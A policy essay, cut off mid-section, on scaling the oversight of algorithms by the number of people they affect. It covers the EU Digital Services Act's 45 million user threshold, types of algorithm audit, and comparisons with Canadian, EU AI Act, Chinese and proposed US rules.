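# Tying the oversight of algorithms to the number of people they affect

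## What it means to tie oversight to reach

Tying oversight to reach means examining an algorithm more closely the more people it affects. For example, a recommender system that chooses and orders what people see on a video app or social network might have 50 million users a month, while a scheduling tool at a small hospital might assign shifts to 200 staff. Under a reach-based scheme, the recommender is subject to outside audits, expert review and supervision by a public authority. The hospital has few obligations, perhaps just a notice telling staff how the tool divides up the night shifts.

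The basic reason to tie oversight to reach is that the same fault affects more people in a more widely used system. A fault that misleads one user in a thousand would mislead 50,000 people through a recommender with 50 million users, and probably nobody through a small scheduling tool. But the number of people affected doesn't measure how badly each is harmed, and the main objection to such schemes is that a small system can do grave harm to the few people it affects.

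The fullest working example is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services. Its final text (Council of the EU, 2022) sets a threshold of 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, about 10% of the population. Once the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates a platform or search engine above that threshold as very large, the company that runs it takes on the law's strictest duties, including a yearly independent audit.

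### Reach, tiers and operators

Reach is the number of people a system affects in a given period, whether or not they use it. The difference between using a system and being affected by it matters most for tools that judge people. If three recruiters use a program to screen 20,000 job applicants, its reach is 20,000. A tier is a class of systems that share the same oversight duties, and a threshold is the reach at which a system moves into a higher tier. The operator is the company or public body that runs the system and is responsible for it, even if it bought the software from someone else. The platform company and the hospital in the opening example are both operators.

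The DSA measures reach in active recipients, a group that includes anyone who views or hears something on a platform, even without clicking, buying or registering. It counts them for the whole service rather than for each algorithm. When a video platform passes 45 million, its recommender, advertising system and other relevant algorithms therefore all enter the top tier of oversight. One odd result is that a minor algorithm on a huge platform can be in the top tier, while a ranking program that one vendor supplies to fifty small platforms stays out, however many people it affects in total.

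### Audits, tests and inspections

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a structured and documented process of gathering and weighing evidence to decide whether something meets specific criteria. Those criteria have to exist before the audit starts. Four British regulators wrote in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022) that an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice".

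Companies sometimes offer an assessment, which is weaker than an audit. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a German Marshall Fund policy paper, describes an assessment as measuring a firm against the firm's own goals. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, often requires outside assessments of a company's privacy programme when it settles a case. Google once submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although in the same period it lost several court rulings over its services, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

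Tests and inspections are ways of getting evidence, and an audit may use both. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a platform obeys the DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of their personal data. A tester sets up accounts for fictional 15-year-olds, gives half of them a strong interest in football, and measures whether those accounts are then shown football advertisements. An inspector searches the records, the advertising system's settings and samples of its code for the rule that should exclude minors. The auditor uses their findings to decide whether the platform complies, and signs an opinion stating that conclusion.

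Solarova and colleagues explain that professional auditing standards list inspection as one of several techniques. Auditors also watch staff at work, interview managers, seek confirmation from outsiders and repeat procedures themselves. In government, "inspection" can also mean a public authority using its legal power to look. For example, the British competition regulator can demand data and code from a business under competition and consumer law, even if the business has never commissioned an audit.

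How much any of these people can learn depends on their access. With black-box access, an examiner can only send inputs and see outputs. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal investigated TikTok this way, using 100 automated accounts that watched videos to work out what the app learned about a viewer and what it would recommend. White-box access lets the examiner inspect code, settings, training data or model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). When the Australian competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel-comparison site Trivago, it found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates.

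Black-box auditing can show that something is wrong, but it generally doesn't explain the cause, so the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum suggests it as a possible first step before a deeper technical audit. An auditor could complete a governance audit without any access to the system, because it covers policies, records and lines of responsibility.

### Who does the auditing

The field classifies auditors by their relationship to the operator. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), which surveyed 152 people in and around algorithmic auditing, provides the most useful scheme for judging independence.

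In a first-party audit, the operator's own staff examine the algorithm. They have the best access and can get faults fixed, but companies seldom publish the results. An exception became public in 2018, when Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

In a second-party audit, the operator hires an outsider. HireVue, a company that screens job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA for such an audit and put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. A third-party auditor has no contract with the operator. The newsroom ProPublica did a third-party audit of a score, sold by the company Northpointe, that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants.

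Other authors define these categories differently. Solarova and colleagues reserve "second-party" for audits by customers or business partners and count certification bodies and public authorities as third parties. The German Marshall Fund classes contracted auditors as second-party, yet calls the DSA's audits third-party. This confusion has consequences, as when Pymetrics, another candidate-screening company, marketed a "third-party audit" that it had funded and that several of its employees had co-written. Many researchers objected in an open letter.

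The contract is the better test because it shows who pays. The DSA's yearly audits are second-party by that test, since the platform hires the firm that judges it. Rules on fees, rotation and side business are meant to protect the firm's judgement. An "independent audit" under the DSA is one done by a firm that is outside the operator's organisation but paid by the operator.

### How reach entered the idea

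The early proposals for auditing algorithms contained no numerical threshold for the people affected. Law-makers added one later.

In *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences that no human can understand*, an extract from their book *Big Data*, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier (2013) argued that predictions drawn from masses of data are harder to trace than the decisions of a conventional program. When a conventional program made a bad decision, an engineer could open the code and find the rule responsible. Google, by contrast, had tested 450 million mathematical models to find the handful of search terms that tracked the spread of flu. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier proposed a new profession of "algorithmists", experts in computing, mathematics and statistics who would review data sources, models and the interpretation of results. Internal algorithmists would work inside companies,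 much as in-house accountants do. External ones would act as impartial auditors when a court or regulation required it, or when a company hired them.

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier hoped that this market-led arrangement would prevent more intrusive regulation. It did not depend on how many people an algorithm affected. They expected individuals with a grievance to call on an algorithmist, such as a patient refused surgery, an inmate denied parole or a mortgage applicant turned down. The extract does mention a size rule from German data-protection law, which obliged companies with roughly ten or more people processing personal information to appoint a data-protection representative. That rule counts a company's employees rather than the people its data work affects.

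Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed independent oversight of algorithms in a 2016 article. In a London lecture in May 2017, he called for a National Algorithm Safety Board modelled on the US body that investigates transport accidents. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars, banks, and drugs* described the plan as covering "high-stakes" algorithms, such as those that fly aircraft or set prices on stock markets. Its example of a harmless algorithm was Facebook's automatic photo tagging, which had enormous reach, so the stakes in its account had little to do with how many people an algorithm affected.

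Days later, in Science Friday's radio interview *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?* (2017), Shneiderman did consider scale. He wanted prior review for algorithms that are "widely used and have potential for damage", as zoning boards review house plans before anyone builds. Reach is half of this test, but he gave no number and no method of counting. Prior review also fits awkwardly with a test based on reach, because an unreleased system has no users. A reviewer would have to forecast its reach or wait until people were using it.

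In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for a US federal agency, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. To decide which ones, he sketched five tiers, from Type 0 to Type 4. Type 0 is a fixed set of instructions. Type 1 has some randomness that people can easily predict and explain. Type 2 is a "black box" whose behaviour is hard or impossible to predict or explain. Types 3 and 4, which were speculative at the time, covered systems that match human intelligence and systems that improve themselves. The agency would scrutinise only the most opaque, complex and dangerous types, leaving out the vast majority of algorithms.

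Neither Tutt's scale nor his three grounds for a central agency (complexity, opacity and dangerousness) depends on how many people an algorithm affects. His sample safety standard for self-driving cars requires, with 95% statistical confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles. Because this is a rate, a fleet of ten cars and a fleet of ten million must meet the same figure, although the larger fleet would kill far more people while meeting it. Tutt also wrote that algorithms predicting which films people will want to watch are "not necessarily dangerous if they fail". His agency might therefore have left a modern video recommender alone, even though it might well count as a black box on his scale.

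The DSA turned this around. The European Commission's 2020 proposal already reserved mandatory independent audits for "very large online platforms", as *Who Audits the Auditors?* records, and the adopted law ties the extra duties expressly to those platforms' reach. Its stated ground, in the Council of the EU's text, is that very large services can cause societal risks "different in scope and impact" from those of smaller ones. The law groups these systemic risks under four heads:

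- the spread of illegal content
- effects on fundamental rights
- effects on elections, civic debate and public security
- effects on public health, minors, personal well-being and gender-based violence

This change in the kind of harm probably explains when oversight began to depend on the number of people affected. A wrongful refusal of parole is just as bad for the prisoner whether the software handles fifty cases or fifty thousand, so writers concerned with such decisions had little reason to count. Distorting an election usually takes a large audience, so reach is part of what makes a system that could do it dangerous. A film recommender looked harmless in 2017, but the video feeds that the DSA now puts in its top tier are closely related to it.

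The EU law also made algorithm auditing compulsory when the algorithmists envisioned in 2013 had barely appeared. Around the time it passed, Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, estimated that there were 10 to 20 reputable algorithm-auditing firms, according to the German Marshall Fund.

### The working parts

A scheme that ties oversight to reach has six steps, in this order: setting the tiers, counting the people affected, auditing, checking the operator's description, reviewing, and enforcing. The recommender with 50 million monthly users would go through all six.

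Law-makers first decide how many tiers there are, where the thresholds lie and what services in each tier must do. Somebody then has to establish that a service has 50 million recipients. Under the DSA, the operator supplies the figure, and the authorities can ask for more frequent reports if the service is growing fast. Once a service is in the top tier, an auditor with a right of access to the relevant data and premises checks whether it meets its legal duties. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one, and must explain any point on which the evidence was inconclusive.

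Much of that evidence starts as the company's own description of its system in documents, notices to users or published code. Even a careful audit is worth little if the description is false, so somebody must compare it with how the system behaves. Somebody must also confirm that the system being examined is the one the public uses. This is difficult when companies update their models often, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum notes that some do so every week or even every day.

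Review brings in people the operator did not choose. The DSA lets public authorities demand data about algorithms, including training data where appropriate, and lets vetted researchers request platform data to study systemic risks.

Whether oversight changes a system depends on enforcement. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and in their July 2020 report the auditors called some of its decisions on posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of their proposals but said the company would not adopt all of them. Facebook had volunteered for the audit, and no rule required it to do more.

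## Why duties rise with the number of people affected, and how laws set the tiers

The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) describes the platforms in the DSA's top tier as those with "the widest reach and therefore the most potential for impact". National regulators and the European Commission coordinate their work on the DSA through the Board. The inference from reach to potential impact summarizes the case for scaling oversight by reach. That case has four premises, some much stronger than others.

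### The case for counting people

Nobody disputes that total harm grows with the number of people exposed if everything else stays the same. The dispute is about that condition, because large and small systems rarely do the same job. A video feed and a benefit-fraud score, for example, differ in how often they fail and in how much each failure harms the person affected.

Software also repeats its errors. Suppose 1,000 benefit offices each write their own scoring rule, and each rule has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. About ten offices will have a faulty rule, and there is practically no chance that all 1,000 will. If the offices instead share one rule with the same 1% chance of a serious fault, the average is still ten faulty offices. But there is now a 99% chance that no office has the fault and a 1% chance that they all have it and go wrong at once, with the same kind of applicant.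 Courts that could handle complaints from ten offices would probably be overwhelmed by complaints from a thousand. However, one audit of the shared rule checks all 1,000 offices.

Some harms are close to zero until an algorithm reaches a certain number of people, and very large beyond that point. In a hypothetical election with ten million voters and a winning margin of 100,000 votes, just over 50,000 people would have to switch sides to reverse the result. A feed that sways slightly more than one viewer in 200 could do this if all ten million voters watched it. With 200,000 viewers, the same feed would sway about 1,000 people, too few to change the result.

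Solarova and colleagues give the example of Romania in 2024, where TikTok's recommender appears to have helped a once-marginal candidate gain support. The Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election that December. Networks of fake accounts were also boosting the candidate, so it is hard to tell how much the recommender contributed.

Elections are mostly national, though, and the DSA's threshold of 45 million recipients applies to the EU as a whole. Only four of the 27 member countries (Germany, France, Italy and Spain) have more than 45 million inhabitants. A platform used only in Romania would stay out of the top tier even if everyone there used it every month, because it would have about 19 million recipients. The election argument is a good reason to count people, but it better supports a threshold set as a share of each electorate than the single EU-wide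 number the EU chose.

A larger service can also spread the cost of an audit over more people. Much of that cost is the same whatever the size of the audience, because somebody has to read the documents, interview the engineers and test the code. An audit costing 1 million euros (an invented figure) would come to 2 cents a person for a service with 50 million users and about 33 euros a person for a system that scores 30,000 benefit claimants. The large service would probably cost more to audit, because it runs in more languages and combines more algorithms, but even at five times the price, its audit would cost only 10 cents a person.

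### Small systems that do serious harm

Reach is only one part of expected harm, which a regulator could estimate like this:

expected harm = people affected × probability of harm to each person × severity

Suppose a video feed reaches 50 million people in a year and harms one in 10,000 of them, with a severity of 1 for each person harmed, such as a few nights of bad sleep. Suppose a benefit-fraud score covers 30,000 people and wrongly flags 5% of them, with a severity of 100 because a wrongly flagged family loses its income for months.

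- Video feed: 50,000,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 5,000
- Fraud score: 30,000 × 0.05 × 100 = 150,000

The fraud score's expected harm is 30 times the feed's, although the feed reaches more than 1,600 times as many people. If a feed of that size should be audited, so should a fraud score with these error rates that affects only 1,000 people, because its expected harm is also 5,000 (1,000 × 0.05 × 100).

The example also weakens the argument from cost. A 1 million euro audit costs 200 euros per unit of expected harm for the feed and less than 7 euros for the fraud score, even though auditing the score looks very expensive per person. If the two audits are equally good at finding faults and getting them fixed, a regulator with money for only one should audit the score.

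All these numbers are made up, which is the first objection a defender of reach would raise. The regulator doesn't know the probability of harm before the audit, which is done largely to find it out. Severity is a judgement, and rating it 3 instead of 100 would cut the fraud score to 4,500, below the feed's. Reach is the only factor a regulator can hope to measure before anyone has examined the system. The formula also leaves out harm to society as a whole, such as a distorted election, which can't be neatly divided into an amount of harm per viewer.

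Still, some small systems have severe effects. Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of cheating on childcare benefits. It often demanded the whole allowance back over a minor mistake, and many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to pick out applications for officials to check, and the model's score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That December the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its unlawful and discriminatory handling of nationality data.

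The 26,000 parents amount to less than 0.06% of the DSA's threshold. The model also scored families whom nobody accused, but even several hundred thousand families would be only around 1% of the threshold. A scheme based on reach alone, with a threshold anywhere near the DSA's, would not have singled out this system.

However, the case is weaker evidence about algorithms than it might seem. The model selected families for checks, but officials made the accusations. Some accusations came years before the model, and others came from fraud investigations that officials ran by hand. The authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law turned small errors into ruinous debts. An audit of the model would probably have found the nationality factor, but it could easily have missed the repayment rule unless the auditors had followed what happened to families after the model flagged them.

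The best defense of using reach is that tiers can combine it with severity. A law could lower the threshold as the stakes rise, for example from 45 million people for entertainment to 1 million for news and 1,000 for anything that can take away a person's income. Or it could put a system in the top tier for passing either a reach test or a severity test. The second approach is easier to run because officials don't have to weigh minor harms to many people against serious harm to a few. But it would put many more systems in the top tier, including some run by town councils with little money for audits.

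The DSA uses reach alone to decide which companies must analyze systemic risks. Under the Council of the EU's text, operators of very large platforms must then weigh the severity and probability of each risk, so something like the formula above determines which risks they should focus on. They could consider, for example, whether a risk affects many people and whether the damage is reversible.

### How five schemes set their tiers

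Laws differ a good deal in what they measure, and most of them don't use reach the way the DSA does.

| Scheme | What brings heavier duties | Role of the number of people | Heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU) | 45 million monthly active recipients | Decides the top tier | Risk assessments, yearly independent audit, data access for researchers |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | Score on a risk questionnaire | Not in the score; a reason for more frequent review | At least two expert reviewers, final decision by a human |
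| AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) | Training compute, or a Commission decision | One criterion among several | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports |
| Rules on human-like AI services (China) | Launch, major changes, or user numbers | Triggers another safety assessment | Assessment filed with a regulator, yearly official review |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (US, proposed) | Company size, or data on over 1 million people | One of several ways to qualify | Impact assessments, yearly summary to a regulator |

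#### The Digital Services Act

Only the DSA's top tier of duties depends on reach. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) sets out the tiers. The most basic duties apply to every intermediary service, including internet access providers. Hosting services have more duties, online platforms and marketplaces have more again, and very large platforms and search engines have the full set. The lower tiers depend mainly on what the service does. A web host must tell a customer why it took down a page, a social network must also run a complaints system, and a marketplace must check who its traders are.

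The Council of the EU's text exempts micro and small enterprises from the extra duties of online platforms, and lets them keep the exemption for 12 months after they outgrow it. The exemption does not apply to a platform that reaches 45 million people, however few employees it has.

The EU's legislators weren't sure that 45 million was the right threshold, so they required an early review. In November 2025 the European Commission concluded that the threshold was "well calibrated" and kept it. By then it had designated 23 platforms and two search engines, and had withdrawn one designation. The Commission must adjust the threshold if the EU's population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level, but the population had grown by 2.7 million, or about 0.6%.

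The Commission's evidence was mostly that the threshold had covered many kinds of service, from app stores to pornography sites, and had covered new ones quickly. This is good evidence that the threshold picks up large services, but it doesn't show that services below it cause less harm, which the Commission could learn only by examining some of them. A wider evaluation is due by 17 November 2027, and the Commission expects that it may have to revisit its conclusions because of generative AI. AI services that legally count as online platforms or search engines are already subject to the same threshold.

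#### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government gives almost no weight to the number of people affected when it sets its tiers. Its directive covers systems that federal institutions use to make, or help make, administrative decisions about their clients. The institution fills in a questionnaire when it designs the system and again before the system goes live. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 points and questions about impact for 52. The rest cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

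The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I runs up to 25%, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75%, and level IV covers everything higher. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, data quality and appeals. Earning at least 80% of the safeguard points lowers a department's risk score by 15%.

That discount can change the tier. A system with 90 risk points scores 53% and belongs in level III. With the discount it has 76.5 points, scores 45% and drops to level II. Under the pre-June 2025 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, while a level II system may decide without direct human involvement. Good paperwork on safeguards could therefore remove the requirement that a human make the final decision.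 Expert review starts at level II. Approval by the department's top official starts at level III, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about the proportion of clients to whom a department will apply the system, but the number of people affected isn't part of the score. A small programme that uses software on all of its 400 clients would answer 100%. A programme that uses it on a fifth of its five million clients would fall in the lowest band, even though the software affects a million people. Absolute numbers matter only for how often an assessment is reviewed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists high service volumes and a large number of affected clients among the reasons to review one more often.

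The levels measure severity. The directive defines them by the likely effect on people's rights, health and economic interests and on ecosystems, and by how long the effect lasts. Level I effects are usually brief and reversible, while level IV effects are often irreversible and perpetual. A benefit-fraud score could be assigned a high level whether it is applied to 300 claimants or 30,000.

But the department that wants the system also does the scoring. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant that helps staff clear pay cases more than a year old. On an older version of the questionnaire, the project got four points because the assistant's work required judgement, three for being under intense public scrutiny and three for having vulnerable clients. The discount lowered its raw score from 54 to 46, which put it in level II.

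The department also gave the assistant the lowest mark, "little to no impact", for its effect on people's economic interests. The clients were public servants with unresolved pay problems. In its written explanation, the department mentioned cost savings and faster resolution of cases, but not what happens to someone whose pay the assistant helps to get wrong. Staff check the assistant's advice and can correct mistakes, so the mark may be defensible, but it shows how much a severity score depends on who fills in the form.

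The Government of Canada amended the directive and the questionnaire on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, and added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act judges general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, first by what they can do. *Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act, attributes systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities" and treats the computation used in training as a rough guide to them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

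Developers know how much compute a model used before they release it, so a law can use compute to attach duties at a stage when reach would still be zero. But better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold slowly goes out of date. The recital therefore calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with tests of capability.

The Commission can also designate a model individually when its training compute is below the threshold, after weighing criteria that include the number of business and end users. Under an annex to the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That figure counts companies, each of which might offer the model to a million customers or to none. Since August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to evaluate and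 test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

The same Act has a separate list of uses that count as high-risk regardless of their reach, including software that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for benefits. Together, the two EU laws come close to the either-or scheme, with the DSA providing the reach test and the AI Act's list providing the severity test, although the duties under each differ.

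#### China's rules for human-like AI services

China's lowest user threshold is 450 times smaller than the DSA's, although China has about three times as many people as the EU. The Chinese rules apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions, but not to customer service bots, work assistants or educational tools. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the rules as adopted on 10 April 2026 and in force since 15 July.

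The law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that an operator must carry out a safety assessment before launch and send the report to the provincial internet regulator. The operator must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, when new technology significantly changes the service, or when the service could threaten national security or the public interest. The assessment covers the number of users, their ages, how long they spend on the service, and how the operator recognises and responds to users in extreme situations.

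Most of the duties apply from the first user. Even a tiny companion app must not offer minors a virtual partner and must show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. The user thresholds therefore serve more to trigger reviews as a service grows than to move it into a new tier of duties.

The low figure makes more sense if one counts hours as well as people. If 100,000 people each talk to a companion chatbot for two hours a day, they spend 6 million hours a month on it, the same total as 45 million recipients of a platform spending eight minutes a month each. A person who confides in a chatbot every evening also has more at stake than someone who glances at a feed. China has in effect combined reach with severity by first choosing a sensitive type of service and then setting a low number for it.

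Operators carry out the assessment themselves, so this is lighter than an independent audit. The regulator reviews the reports in writing each year and can order a new assessment or inspect the premises if an operator has skipped one. The maximum fine under the rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for a large company, but the authorities can also order an operator to stop providing the service.

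#### The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act

Members of Congress have introduced several versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019, but none has passed. The 2023 version sets its thresholds by company rather than by system. It would cover a company that uses algorithms in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or credit, if the company had more than $50 million in average annual revenue, was worth more than $250 million, or held identifying data on more than 1 million people for use in such systems. Covered companies would have to assess the effects of those systems and send a yearly summary to the Federal Trade Commission.

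Using revenue to set duties is a crude substitute for counting the people affected. A rich company would have to assess a hiring tool it uses on 200 applicants, while a small company could use a similar tool on 900,000 people without having to assess it. But revenue is easy to check, and most of the companies that have duties can afford them.

### Drawing the lines

#### One threshold or several

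A single threshold is easy to understand and check, but it makes a platform's duties rise abruptly. Airbnb's *Information on average monthly active recipients in the European Union* gives a figure of about 33.5 million for the six months to January 2024, roughly three-quarters of the DSA's threshold. A platform of that size doesn't need a yearly independent audit, while one that reaches the threshold needs the audit and takes on the rest of the top tier's duties. The risk is unlikely to rise as sharply between those two sizes.

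A law could increase duties in steps, for example a self-assessment at 1 million people, an outside audit every three years at 10 million, and a yearly audit at 45 million. More steps mean more thresholds to argue over and more services whose numbers somebody has to verify. But each counting mistake matters less, because if the authorities overestimate a service's audience by 5%, it moves up at most one modest step too early. Since counts of online audiences are rough, that seems a fairly strong argument for steps. The DSA slightly softens the sharp jump in duties at its own threshold by averaging the count over six months, so that one busy month doesn't put a service in the top tier.

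#### Staying just below the line

Any threshold gives operators a reason to stay under it. The DSA counts each service separately, so a company with two platforms of 30 million recipients each has no very large platform. The law's rules on linked companies stop a big group from passing off a subsidiary as a small enterprise, but they don't combine the audiences of separate platforms.

For most platforms, though, shrinking or splitting would be an expensive way to avoid an audit. People join a social network or marketplace because other people are already there, and advertisers pay to reach them. Two fast-growing marketplaces did not limit their growth. According to the European Commission, Shein opened its site to outside traders in the EU in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly recipients the following February. Temu started there in April 2023 and reported about 93.7 million by October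 2024.

Two companies' growth well past the threshold of 45 million users doesn't show that no others are staying just below it. Platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, so anyone who collected them could see a cluster just under the threshold. Disputing the count is easier than giving up users. The fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation in court and lost in September 2025.

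#### Non-profits

A platform can reach many people without earning much money. Wikipedia has been in the DSA's top tier since April 2023, alongside Facebook and Amazon's store, but the foundation that runs it relies largely on donations. Suppose an audit costs 1 million euros and a platform has 50 million users. The audit would take 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns 10 euros per user a year, but 20% for a charity that raises 10 cents per user.

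Part of the EU's reasoning also applies poorly to a donation-funded encyclopedia. One reason the Council of the EU's text gives for the top tier is that very large services generally optimise their design for business models that are often driven by advertising. But a false statement about a vaccine does the same damage whether or not the site makes a profit. A blanket exemption for non-profits would also tempt commercial operators to put a foundation nominally in charge.

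The DSA partly addresses the problem. Ten Thije and van Hoboken point out in *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* that services in the top tier pay a fee for their own supervision. The law caps that fee at 0.05% of the operator's worldwide net income, so an operator with no surplus pays nothing. The steps an operator takes to reduce risks must also be proportionate to its economic capacity. Neither provision covers the cost of the audit itself. A law could use the fees of profitable platforms to cover that cost, or allow a non-profit with several clean audits to be audited only every two or three years.

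#### Many small users of one model

If fifty hospitals buy the same program for deciding which patients to see first, and each uses it on 600 people a month, the program affects 30,000 people a month. If it underrates chest pain in women, it does so at all fifty hospitals. But when a threshold applies to each operator separately, the program counts as fifty small systems, and its combined reach is not measured. The same problem arises with the benefit offices that share one scoring rule.

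The remedy is to measure a system's reach at the supplier, across all its customers. The AI Act does this for general-purpose models by placing duties on the developer and considering how many businesses use the model. The 2023 US bill would also cover companies that build decision systems for others, with lower thresholds of $5 million in revenue or $25 million in value. Canada's questionnaire includes questions about who developed a system and whether it came off the shelf, but each department scores its own project, so there is no total for the people affected by one product used in ten departments.

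A supplier can reasonably object that it doesn't control how its customers use the program. One hospital may set a stricter cut-off than another, or treat much older patients than those in the training data, and a program that works well in Lyon may fail in a rural clinic. It would make sense for the supplier to pay for one deep audit of the shared program, and for each hospital to record its settings and check the results on its own patients. For that to work, suppliers would have to report how many customers they have and how many people those customers use the program on, because no single hospital knows the total.

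## How the people affected are counted

The DSA's active recipients include people who only look at a service, but not people affected by an algorithm they never see, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software. Counting the two groups requires different methods.

### From a visit to a designation

A person becomes an active recipient by engaging with a service at least once in the period (Gülen, 2025, *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe*). Watching one video is enough. For a search engine, the person has to enter a query and see the results. Under the DSA's preamble, someone who uses both the app and the website should count once where possible, and an operator may leave out bots if it can recognise them without extra tracking. Because the law doesn't make operators track individuals to get the number right, someone who opens a site on a phone and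 a laptop without logging in may count twice.

The operator then averages the monthly figures over six months. Suppose a video app has 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50 million recipients in successive months. Its average is exactly 45 million, which is enough for the top tier. The app passed 45 million in the fourth month, but its average didn't reach that level until the sixth, so the method reacts slowly to fast growth. The average also doesn't measure how many different people used the app during the six months. That number would be higher than 50 million if some first-month users had left by the last month.

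Since 17 February 2023, operators of online platforms and search engines have had to publish this average every six months. The Commission and national authorities can ask how an operator calculated it, and the Commission can use other information if the operator publishes nothing. In practice, the Commission generally relies on the operator's figure. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission's list of designated services includes a caveat that the operators supplied the numbers and that the Commission reserves its judgement on their methods.

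A service that passes the threshold takes on the top tier's duties only if the Commission designates it, and the duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the operator. A service must stay below 45 million users for a full year to leave the tier. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornographic site, on 27 May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later.

For most services in the top tier, a counting error of a few percent makes no difference. Google Search declares 364 million monthly recipients, about eight times the threshold of 45 million. But the gaming platform Roblox declared 46.6 million before its designation in August 2026. If 4% of those were duplicates, its real audience was about 44.7 million, which was too small for designation. The Commission lists the pornographic site XNXX at exactly 45 million.

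The Commission has used a different count to divide the cost of its supervision among the platforms. For the 2023 fees, it applied one method to all of them, based on data from outside firms. Such data makes the platforms easier to compare and gives them less chance to distort their own numbers, but the outside firms have to estimate figures that the platforms can look up in their own records.

TikTok and Meta challenged the fees in the EU General Court, which hears companies' complaints against Commission decisions. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and Meta's parallel case, the judges annulled the fee decisions but temporarily kept their effects in place. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the counting method was too important to appear only in the individual decisions. The Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.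 Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, noted that the judges didn't settle whether outside data is a fair way to count users. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) lists new cases by Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat, which object to the user metrics among other things.

### Why the threshold is 45 million

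The EU had about 447 million inhabitants in 2020, and lawmakers set the threshold at about a tenth of that, 45 million. The European Commission describes this number as an "operational threshold" for significant reach. Lawmakers reasoned that a failure by a service of that size may harm many people in several member countries and can be hard to identify.

This is a reason to have a high threshold, but it doesn't explain why a tenth is better than a twelfth or an eighth. A service with 40 million recipients can also harm many people in several countries. The number is best seen as a convention that is easy to remember and defend. The rule for updating it changes little, since the 5% population growth needed to trigger an increase would raise it only to roughly 47 million.

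The Commission's review of November 2025 kept the threshold and reported that it had caught more services than the EU forecast when preparing the law. The review also noted that more and more services combine functions that the DSA treats as a platform or a search engine with functions that it doesn't, such as private messaging or a shop's sale of its own goods. Whatever the threshold, someone has to decide which part of such a service's audience counts. The Commission wants its designations to be broad enough to keep up with these mixed services. The fashion retailer Zalando, which is one of them, has already challenged its count in court.

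### Zalando and Amazon in court

Zalando sells its own stock of clothes and cosmetics and lets other sellers offer goods on its site through a Partner Programme. The site is an online platform under the DSA only because Zalando publishes information from third parties through that programme. When the Commission designated the site in April 2023, it counted the entire audience of more than 83 million people a month. Zalando said the relevant number was around 30 million, an estimate based on the value of the goods sold through the programme.

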